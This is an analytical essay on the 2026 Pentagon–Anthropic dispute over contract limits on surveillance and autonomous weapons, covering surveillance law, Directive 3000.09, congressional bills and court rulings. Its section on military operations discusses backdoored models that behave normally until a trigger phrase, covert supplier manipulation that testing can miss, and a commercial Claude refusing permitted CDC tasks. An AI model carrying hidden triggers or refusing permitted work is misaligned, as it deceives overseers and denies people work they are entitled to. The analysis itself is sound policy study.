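The contract also includes language that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The oversight condition could apply to weapons alone or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, mass surveillance with a human supervisor would satisfy it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."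 A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for these purposes without appropriate human oversight.

Google can still decline particular projects. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Withdrawing limited what Google would build for the military, but it did not give Google control over how the military uses Gemini, its general-purpose model.

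### xAI and the May 1 announcement

Much less is known about xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI reached its classified agreement in February, and Fortune (2026) reported that it too accepted use for "any lawful purpose." No public information shows that xAI secured exceptions or kept control over filters. The xAI and Google documents released to The Intercept contain no "System Oversight" section, but this is weak evidence that the companies have no such terms, because the Pentagon had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

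On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and discloses no limits or safeguards. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some companies were under contract while others were still finalizing details. The Pentagon did not specify when the models would become available or what it would pay.

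OpenAI's compromise may not suit all eight companies, because they supply different things. Michael told CNBC that the group included open-source providers, developers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. If the Pentagon runs an open model on its own computers, the developer can't filter requests through a cloud service. Reflection had not yet released a model publicly when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in July why the Pentagon had chosen it.

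Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She requested the full terms by July 20 and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same language and whether OpenAI's had changed since February. The public has few other ways to learn the terms. Poulson, an independent journalist, explains that the Pentagon favors "other transaction" agreements for AI work, which the federal spending website does not have to list. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other suppliers' classified contracts.

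## Whether the law is a sufficient limit, and the case for Congress to set one

An all-lawful-uses clause protects the public only as far as the law does, and OpenAI's contract also depends on the law for most of its limits. The law on surveillance is a mixture of constitutional rules, statutes and a presidential order, most of them written decades before computers could read and summarize a million people's records. There is hardly any law specific to autonomous weapons, only a Pentagon policy.

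### What surveillance law restricts

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The government usually needs a warrant from a judge before it searches someone's home or phone, or listens to their calls. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose this protection for records they have given to a company, such as bank statements and the phone numbers they dial.

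The court made an exception in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The court held that they needed one, because such records give a detailed picture of a person's life even if other people could have seen each movement. The ruling covered records the government had forced a company to hand over, and the court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a willing seller.

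The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 governs wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. An agency needs an order from a special court to target an American. It doesn't need a separate order for each foreigner it targets abroad, even when it collects the messages through American companies. In doing so, it also collects what Americans write to those foreigners.

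Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of the intelligence work that the act does not, most of it overseas. The order allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A president can amend the order without asking Congress.

*All Lawful Use* describes how these rules work for bulk data. An agency may not set out to gather the communications of millions of Americans, but it may tap an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda and keep the American messages it also picks up. It may then run only targeted searches of that database, such as a search for one person it suspects of spying. Officials call building the database "gathering" and use "collecting" only for searching it, which is how a director of national intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency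 collected data on millions of Americans.

Government lawyers can also change what counts as lawful. During the War on Terror, President George W. Bush's lawyers concluded that he could authorize mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign. The program later moved under court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. Until then, an all-lawful-uses clause would have covered the program based on a legal opinion the public had not seen.

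### Why an agency can buy what it could not seize

Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read, and data brokers sell those records to advertisers, banks and governments. The usual warrant rules apply when an agency forces someone to hand over records or intercepts messages, so they don't clearly apply when it buys records from a broker. A separate law stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving the government many of their customers' records, but it generally doesn't stop a broker from selling much the same information if it came from a weather app.

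Other laws restrict what an agency may write down about Americans, wherever the facts came from, so *All Lawful Use* goes too far in concluding that the government can do whatever it wants with purchased data. The paper treats the kind of location record covered by the 2018 *Carpenter* ruling as the main enforceable exception, but that ruling may not cover purchases at all. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought.

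In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and she called this incidental collection. But an agency that buys data on Americans obtains it on purpose. The rules on incidental collection were written for intercepted messages and may not protect people whose data is purchased.

### A million profiles, step by step

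Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency wants to find foreign agents in an American city. It buys a year of location and browsing records for the city's million residents and has a model assemble a profile of each one. The table covers the case where the search is a properly authorized mission and the agency follows its approved procedures.

| Step | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Buy browsing records from a broker | Permitted | No warrant rule clearly covers a voluntary sale |
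| Buy location records from a broker | Unsettled | Agencies treat it as permitted, but the Supreme Court has not said whether *Carpenter* reaches purchases |
| Match devices to names with other purchased data | Permitted | The agency is combining records it already holds |
| Have a model write a profile of every resident | Unsettled | No statute deals specifically with this kind of analysis, and a court might treat the finished profile as a search |
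| Record each resident's protests and political views | Restricted | The Privacy Act of 1974 limits government records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights |
| Add private messages from intelligence databases | Restricted | Agencies may search those databases only in a targeted way |
| Wiretap the residents whom the model finds most suspicious | Restricted | Each American target requires a court order |

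The firm restrictions come late in the process. By the time the agency needs a judge, it already has a million profiles.

Until recently, the work of writing the profiles would have stopped the project. If an analyst needed an hour for each resident, the job would take about 500 years of full-time work. AI can now do that work, which is the kind of change behind Amodei's argument that the law lags behind AI, and the law on writing such profiles is unsettled. The residents could argue, following *Carpenter*, that a year of a person's movements and reading reveals far more than any single record. But they would first have to learn that the profiles existed, and then persuade a court that they had a right to sue. *All Lawful Use* notes that courts have often refused to hear challenges to the president's claimed powers over foreign intelligence surveillance because the people suing lacked that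 right.

The restriction on political records is also weaker than it looks. It has exceptions for records that a statute authorizes and for authorized law enforcement. A model can also reveal someone's politics without being asked to. A profile that lists a resident's weekly visits to a mosque or a union hall, along with the newspapers they read, would reveal most of what a column for political views would.

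When the law is unsettled, an all-lawful-uses clause lets the Pentagon's lawyers decide which uses are legal until a court or Congress overrules them. In practice, the clause therefore covers uses that nobody has yet ruled illegal, as well as those that are clearly legal.

### The Pentagon's reply on surveillance

The Pentagon replies that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that it has no interest in doing it. This reply has some merit. The government may not wiretap the public at large, inspectors general and congressional committees oversee the intelligence agencies, and nobody in the dispute has produced a Pentagon plan to profile a city. A contract also cannot forbid every wrong a customer might commit.

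According to *All Lawful Use*, the government uses "mass surveillance" to mean searching its own databases en masse, not building them. An official could therefore sincerely say that the Pentagon does no mass surveillance while an agency under him bought the records of a million residents. Both Anthropic and an ordinary person would call that purchase mass surveillance.

The difference may have mattered in the negotiations, where the last obstacle, according to Amodei, was the analysis of bulk data. If the Pentagon had thought all such analysis was illegal, it would have had little reason to insist on it. But the Pentagon may have been protecting harmless uses, such as studying shipping or disease, that a broadly worded restriction could have barred.

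A lack of interest also says little about the next secretary of defense, who will inherit the same clause.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Suppliers and officials argued over the current version, issued in January 2023. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has activated it. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

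This standard is less strict than most people would guess. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but it can then operate autonomously, without anyone controlling it by hand.

For example, an officer studies a stretch of desert road, sees no civilian traffic, and launches 20 drones to destroy any armored vehicles they find there in the next hour. The drones pick the vehicles. The officer has used judgment about where, when and why to attack, which may well satisfy the directive, but Anthropic's prohibition would still keep Claude from choosing the targets.

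The directive also requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military uses it in operations, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon must also go through rigorous testing. The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, such as a supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

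This process is serious and would probably stop a careless project. But everyone in it works for the secretary of defense or advises him. The under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. Any reviewing official can ask for a waiver in case of "urgent military need," and the deputy secretary can grant it.

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029, and the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons in unclassified form. A committee could therefore learn of a waiver a month after the weapon went into use. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send a new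 notice if a waiver runs longer than expected.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security that ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The stated aims included keeping up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and respecting the chain of command. These aims don't show whether the new version should be looser or stricter.

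The deadline fell in early September. If Hegseth met it, OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons may now depend on a text that did not exist when the company signed, because the limit refers to "Department policy."

### The case for letting Congress decide

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, argues that both companies were trying to do a job that isn't theirs and that contracts cannot replace proper rules for the use of AI in war and intelligence. She points out that the directive is internal policy, not a statute, and that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, privately and without congressional oversight. She also worries about systems that only suggest targets, which don't qualify as autonomous weapons but still contribute to people's deaths.

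Rosen complained in March that the Pentagon updates such directives too slowly for a technology that moves this fast. Trump's 90-day order addressed the delay. It also supports her other point more strongly than her own argument did, because a rule that the executive branch can rewrite in three months is a poor limit on that branch.

The general argument against making policy by contract is strong. A contract binds only the parties that signed it. The public usually can't read it, either side can ask to change it, and it covers one company's product. If Anthropic forbids a use and xAI allows it, Americans are protected from that use of Claude but not of Grok. A statute would cover both, along with any open-weight model the Pentagon runs on its own computers, which may not be subject to any supplier's terms. It would also take the decision away from the "unelected tech executives" Hegseth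 objects to, so his argument about accountability supports letting Congress decide at least as well as it supports letting him decide.

Six Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Elissa Slotkin, took a position close to this in March 25 letters to AI suppliers, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). They wrote that the "ultimate responsibility" for binding rules rests with Congress, but that "in the interim it is reasonable" for suppliers to set terms for their products. They distrusted an "any lawful use" standard at this moment because, they said, the Pentagon had routinely sidelined military attorneys in recent lethal operations in Latin America. Such a standard is a weaker limit when the lawyers who would interpret it are excluded.

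The senators' questions also show what Congress didn't know. They asked each supplier whether it had trained or tested its models for lethal autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance of Americans. They asked whether engineers with security clearances had any way to warn bosses without them, and whether the company would tell Congress if it found the military misusing its product. That last question suggests the senators were not confident in their own oversight.

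Warren put similar questions to the Pentagon in July. She asked whether Hegseth planned to modify Directive 3000.09, how his department decides what level of judgment is "appropriate," and whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyze bulk data about Americans. She also wrote that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and the Pentagon's lawyers presumably agree.

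### The bills of 2026

Several senators, nearly all of them Democrats, introduced bills in the spring and early summer. Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act covers both subjects Anthropic had fought over. The others are more detailed and differ in what they would control.

Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on June 2, comes closest to the example of the million profiles. It defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer a person's habits, movements, associations or routines, and has a separate term for a "dossier, watchlist, score, profile, targeting package" or similar record built around an individual. The bill classes certain analysis of people inside the country as "high-consequence," along with autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting. Before the military could deploy such a system, an official at under secretary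 level or above would have to find in writing that it had passed testing and legal review. The Pentagon would normally have to give Congress 15 days' notice before the first use of each category, but in extraordinary circumstances it could give notice up to 48 hours afterward.

Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) is an attempt to define human control more firmly. A commander or operator would have to understand the setting in which a weapon operates, and be able to supervise, intervene in or end its use of force. In the desert example, the officer would need some way to call the drones back. Anthropic wanted more than this, since a person who can stop an attack has not necessarily chosen the target.

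Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would set safety rules for systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets," and would require the Pentagon to name accountable people for each one. The rules would cover target suggestions like those Claude made inside Maven, which Anthropic's prohibition did not cover. Schiff told The Debrief that his legislation would also protect Americans from "unlawful domestic surveillance." If the bill's text went no further than that phrase, it would not address the purchases, since the complaint is that they are lawful.

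### The defense authorization act

None of these bills is likely to pass alone. Congress usually settles such matters in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, because it is one of the few bills that nearly always passes. Congress was considering two versions of the act for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

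The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the AI text comes largely from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text, so the idea has support beyond its sponsors.

Under that text, the Pentagon would have to ensure that its people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." The first phrase comes from the directive. The bill adds to it by requiring that weapons:

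- allow human supervision and some method of intervening or stopping
- have fail-safes that permit manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- comply with the law of armed conflict, treaties and Pentagon policy

Section 1653 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense," covers a subject that Congress had until then left to the department. It would write the existing senior review into law, set up a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand had also proposed forbidding AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but the section would not do that.

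The surveillance language is harder to judge. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. On its face, that covers the million profiles. But Liang found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic bills, and one exception for authorized intelligence work can remove most of a general ban's effect.

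The House version would require much less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, and the update would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and identify who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. A proposed amendment sent to the House Rules Committee (2026) on June 23 listed AI surveillance and profiling among the risks of advanced systems, but only where they "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law." An agency that believes purchased data implicates neither could keep using it under that wording.

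Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the Senate draft. The advocacy group is led by Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who had criticized OpenAI's terms. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, praised the draft's privacy assessments and incident repository, and said the House had failed to strengthen human control. In the group's poll, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Hegseth could probably agree with that statement too, so it is of limited use as a guide to drafting.

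Senators moved to take up their version of the defense authorization act in July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put AI limits in the act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number in mid-November, so it had apparently not yet become law. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and the bill dies if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

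### If Congress does not act

One objection to waiting for Congress is that it may not act. In April 2024, for example, the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying much of the information they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it. Agencies had been buying such data for years by then, and lawmakers knew about it.

This history complicates Amodei's argument as well as the senators'. Congress knew about the purchases and failed to agree on a ban, so a supplier cannot say it is only forbidding the use until lawmakers notice. Some members voted against the ban because they thought police and intelligence agencies should be able to buy what any advertiser can. A supplier that forbids the use is therefore taking one side of an ongoing political argument, although it may still say that nobody debated what happens when a model can read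 all the data at once.

Congress is also slow when it does act. In the fiscal 2026 act, it gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act's definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users in a year. A tool that 20 analysts used to profile a city might never get the required assessment.

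The same act does show that Congress can settle a question about suppliers. It made part of missile defense an "inherently governmental function" that only federal employees or the armed forces may perform. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes this as a rebuff to companies that hoped to own the system and rent it to the Pentagon. But Congress did nothing about similar rental arrangements for surveillance and targeting software, including Maven.

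So the senators' "interim" could last a long time. Their position is sensible if a law is coming within a year or two. If no law comes, it leaves either the suppliers or the Pentagon in charge of the limits. Rosen and Hegseth both object to supplier control, and the senators object to Pentagon control.

### If Congress permits what the supplier forbids

Congress may also pass limits that disappoint the people asking for them. Liang describes even the Senate text, the stricter of the two, as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Congress does not seem to intend a ban on these weapons, since the Senate Armed Services Committee lists among the bill's achievements that it permits a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

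If that text became law, the drones on the desert road would probably be legal, as long as the officer could supervise and stop them. Anthropic's prohibition would then be stricter than a rule that elected lawmakers had considered and passed. The company could still argue that Claude makes too many mistakes, since the law would not make it more accurate.

The Senate text would at least require the government to check that claim. The Pentagon's testing office would have to show that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If Claude failed, the law would keep it out of the weapon even without a restriction in Anthropic's contract. However, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and the office may end up approving systems it doesn't have the staff to test.

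A more basic weakness of putting the directive's language into a statute is that Hegseth's department would still decide which levels of human judgment are "appropriate," even though he could no longer delete that requirement. One expert, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that writing the directive into law is necessary but insufficient, and that without more specific rules human oversight could be "ceremonial." Basumallik and colleagues add that the Senate text doesn't directly address the existing waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could keep granting them.

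They also suggest letting any detailed rules expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them. That would suit a technology that changes this fast. But Congress often fails to act, and the limits would lapse if it didn't renew them each time.

Even a vague statute would have the advantage of changing many contracts at once. Suppliers that accepted an all-lawful-uses clause agreed to whatever the law allows, so a new ban on profiling Americans would limit what the Pentagon could do under every contract with that clause, with no renegotiation and no supplier to blame for the restriction. A law that expressly allowed the profiling would apply to the same contracts just as quickly.

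## Whether a supplier's limits protect or endanger military operations

The Pentagon and its suppliers disagree about safety as well as authority. Pentagon officials say a supplier that sets its own limits can endanger troops during an operation, while Anthropic says its two prohibitions prevent Claude from being used for jobs it would do badly. Which side is right depends largely on what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it and how often the model makes mistakes.

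### The technical claims in Michael's memorandum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed only one analysis behind the designation, Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2. In it, Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation." He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines.

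He also described "drift," in which a model gets worse as its developer introduces new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a black box, a system whose workings its users cannot inspect, and that the system might contain "hidden biases or backdoors."

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. The government offered no evidence against their account of the technology.

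| Michael's claim | Evidence before the California court |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems |
| Anthropic could change Claude's behavior during an operation | Changing the behavior means training a replacement, which the Pentagon must approve before using it |
| Claude could drift | A deployed model is static and cannot change or degrade on its own |
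| Claude could contain hidden biases or back doors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test every version first; the government did not explain why those tests would miss such flaws |

This evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, who had an interest in the result. But the Pentagon had been running Claude Gov for a year and was auditing it for malicious changes. If Anthropic had kept a way to access the model, the government was well placed to find it, and it never told the court that the audit had found anything.

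Michael soon dropped his most alarming claim. In a March 17 declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern." Judge Lin took these changes as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. But Michael may have misunderstood how Claude runs on the Pentagon's computers and corrected himself after reading Anthropic's evidence. In either case, Anthropic had no means of causing the emergency described in his memorandum.

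A static model can still become less useful if an enemy changes tactics or new weapons appear. But that is a reason to want new versions, which became the main focus of the government's argument.

### What a new version could change

*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July 30 hearing, reports that government lawyer James Harlow compared Claude with a rifle. The Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed its specifications, he said, but it can't do that with a frontier AI model. Each update therefore gives the supplier another chance to add a limit without saying so. Lin asked whether the same was true of drones, since any new shipment might contain software that made them destroy themselves. Harlow replied that AI models are far larger and harder to inspect than ordinary software.

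Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said all of this was equally true of every company that makes frontier models. He added that a saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything it wanted and then sabotaged the product, rather than argue openly over contract terms.

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government's worry. At the May argument, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested forgetting "the concern about the kill switch" because the Pentagon had another concern, that the "model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines."

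Katsas concluded in his September opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the court answered that the company shapes Claude through training in each new version. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the Pentagon could not avoid this by keeping an old version, because it cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber."

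Under the law the appeals court applied, manipulation can be well meant, and the court did not accuse Anthropic of a secret plot. Anthropic openly trains limits into Claude. The court cited as examples Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and its training to respect privacy and political freedom. A new version with somewhat stronger training of this kind might refuse a task that the old one performed, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it to.

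Suppose Anthropic delivers a new Claude Gov that is better at analysis but more often refuses to handle data about Americans. The Pentagon's testers give it prompts modeled on real work and compare its answers with how such models usually behave and with answers from people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this evaluation. If the testers find too many refusals, they can reject the new version and keep using the old one. The Pentagon then goes without the improvements for a while, but operations are at risk only if the testers miss the problem.

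Testers are unlikely to miss a common refusal. If they run 3,000 prompts and Claude refuses none, they can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. They can't assume the same rate for other kinds of requests. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, and testers would not discover this unless a prompt contained the trigger.

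Testing can't rule out that kind of sabotage, so the government has a point that it must trust its suppliers to some degree. But it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black box model. An all-lawful-uses clause wouldn't help much. The government argued that Anthropic could alter a model "preemptively and surreptitiously" whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, and a company willing to hide a limit in its model would presumably also sign the clause.

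Limits that a supplier openly trains into a model are the more likely problem, and buyers can prepare for them. Wei and Shu observe that even a beneficial update can change which errors a model makes and whether it will process certain requests. That is one reason they want the state to control updates. The Pentagon already had that control, because it had to approve any replacement for the version of Claude it was running. But in early 2026 it had no other leading model on its classified systems. If Anthropic's next version had been unusable, the Pentagon would have had to choose between keeping an aging model and hurriedly changing suppliers.

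Replacing Claude may not have reduced the risk of technical interference, because OpenAI's filters could interrupt a model in use and Anthropic had no way to do so. The Pentagon may still trust OpenAI more, but that judgment is about the company and has little to do with its technology.

### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government cited three incidents to show that its fear of Anthropic was more than theoretical. Only one, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved Claude declining to do something.

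Harlow told Lin that those refusals, by the commercial version of Claude, showed what the Pentagon feared, which was that a built-in limit would block a permitted task when the lives of soldiers and civilians might depend on the answer. The appeals court also relied on refusals, writing that Claude's restrictions had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion."

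The incident shows that a limit can block work its designers never meant to prevent, and it suggests that repairs can be slow. Anthropic says it worked promptly on the problem, but an email from the negotiations, which began in December 2025, described the issue as only "almost resolved." A public health agency can usually wait for a repair or do the work another way, but a unit under attack may not be able to.

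The commercial model's refusals at the health agency are weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained to refuse less and which the Pentagon tested on its own kinds of work. Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought Anthropic had caused the refusals maliciously or even carelessly. The refusals were also unrelated to the two prohibitions, since the commercial model would presumably have refused the same prompts even if Anthropic had dropped both in 2024.

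### The question about an operation abroad

The government also cited a question an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny reports that news stories in the court record connect the question to the January raid in Venezuela.

Nobody has published what the executive asked. When Lin asked for the wording, Harlow said it was unsuitable for the public record because it concerned active operations. He insisted that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper, and that the contractor had become concerned too. Lin asked whether the executive might only have doubted that Claude suited the job. Harlow said the record ruled that out, but Lin later found that the record did not show whether the concern was about morality, the law, Claude's abilities or something else.

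The California court described the episode as a remark that led to no action, followed by Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection. The appeals court instead described it as a dispute over whether the two prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. Michael's memorandum does not fit the appeals court's account well, because he wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If so, he was worried about an executive's apparent disapproval of something the contract allowed, and not about the prohibitions themselves.

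A supplier's disapproval of an operation could affect what it provides later. Harlow argued that a "corporate moral judgment" might end up in a future version of Claude. An executive who disliked a raid could also argue for stricter terms at the next renewal, or for leaving the defense business. The Pentagon can reasonably consider these possibilities when choosing a supplier, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic had interfered with an operation or was preparing to.

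### The call for an exception

The remaining incident is the disputed December 4 remark about calling Anthropic for exceptions. Even if Michael's version is accurate, the remark is less alarming than it sounds, given the evidence about Claude's technology.

A call to Anthropic would not have changed what Claude did. An officer could still have made the request without calling. If Claude's training led it to refuse, Anthropic's permission would not have helped, because Anthropic could not alter the deployed model. The call would have affected only whether the officer was complying with the contract.

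Some officers would still have waited for permission, and people could have died because of the delay. But that danger came from a contract procedure, which the two sides could have rewritten, for example to let the military act first in an emergency and report the use afterward.

The incidents show that Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude can create uncertainty for the people who depend on it, particularly when they have no other model to use. None of the incidents shows Anthropic tampering with a model, and none involved Claude failing in combat.

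### Whether Claude is ready for the forbidden uses

Anthropic's prohibitions may also prevent mistakes that Claude would make if the military used it for the forbidden work. The size of that benefit depends on Claude's reliability. Amodei told Michael that the company had based its judgment on training and testing, but Lin's account of the evidence includes no error rate from Anthropic or the Pentagon for either use.

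Anthropic says its government customers had only praise for Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions. But they were praising work the contract allowed, such as analyzing intelligence. A model that writes excellent summaries may still be poor at telling an ambulance from an armored vehicle through smoke.

As the appeals court described fully autonomous use, Claude would be a system that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target," decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the weapon. If it got each of those three steps right 99% of the time, and errors were independent, about 3% of attacks would go wrong. At the pace of the first day of the war with Iran, when American forces struck 1,000 targets, that would be about 30 attacks a day. Some of the errors would be harmless, such as a missile failing to launch, but others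 would kill the wrong people.

These figures are invented, and Claude's real error rate could be much lower or much higher. They illustrate why accuracy that would be outstanding in an office may be unacceptable in a weapon. Language models can also make mistaken judgments because of flaws in their training data, and the California court noted that such risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision. A person who reviews each target might catch the mistake.

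Mass surveillance has a different problem. The people an agency is looking for are very rare, so even an accurate model can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 foreign agents live in the city of one million that the Pentagon profiled in the earlier example, and Claude classifies 99% of people correctly. It would find 99 of the agents but also flag 9,999 innocent residents, so only about one in 100 people on the list would be an agent. The list might still help the Pentagon decide whom to examine more closely, but thousands of innocent people would come under suspicion.

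Part of the government's case against Anthropic also supports the weapons prohibition. Harlow called frontier AI inherently opaque, Michael's memorandum described it as vulnerable to manipulation, and Katsas summarized the Pentagon's worry as unpredictability. If a model is too opaque for anyone to find a hidden limit, it is also too opaque for anyone to find a hidden flaw in how it chooses targets.

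Anthropic's argument has a matching weakness. The company told the court that the Pentagon's testing could catch unwanted behavior in a new version of Claude. If so, the Pentagon can ask why its testers can't also judge whether Claude is ready to control a weapon.

### Comparing a refusal with a mistake

Both sides can partly escape these contradictions, because unwanted refusals are easier to test for than an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Testers can find unwanted refusals by giving Claude a large sample of ordinary requests and counting how many it refuses. To approve an autonomous weapon, they have to find rare mistakes under conditions that are hard to reproduce, including bad weather, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to fool the system. Even 3,000 realistic trials without a wrong target would not rule out an error rate of nearly one in 1,000, which at 1,000 targets a day could mean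 a wrong target almost every day.

The harm from a refusal or a mistake also depends on the task. When Claude refuses to analyze a document, the analyst can see the failure and reword the request, try another model or read the document. A mistaken strike can't be undone, and the system that carried it out registers it as a success.

The military should usually accept quite a few refusals to avoid one wrongful attack. Suppose an autonomous system receives 1,000 proper orders to attack, refuses 10, and hits civilians in one of the other 990 attacks. Retraining it to refuse less would be a mistake if the retrained system hit civilians twice and the 10 missed targets were trucks that a pilot could have found an hour later.

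Missile defense reverses this comparison. If a missile is a minute from a crowded base, a refusal could kill hundreds of people, while firing at a harmless object may waste only an expensive interceptor. The comparison changes again if airliners are nearby. Michael's example of a hypersonic attack is persuasive because it is one of the few cases in which refusing is clearly worse than acting, so it is a much weaker guide to the use of drones to hunt for people in a town.

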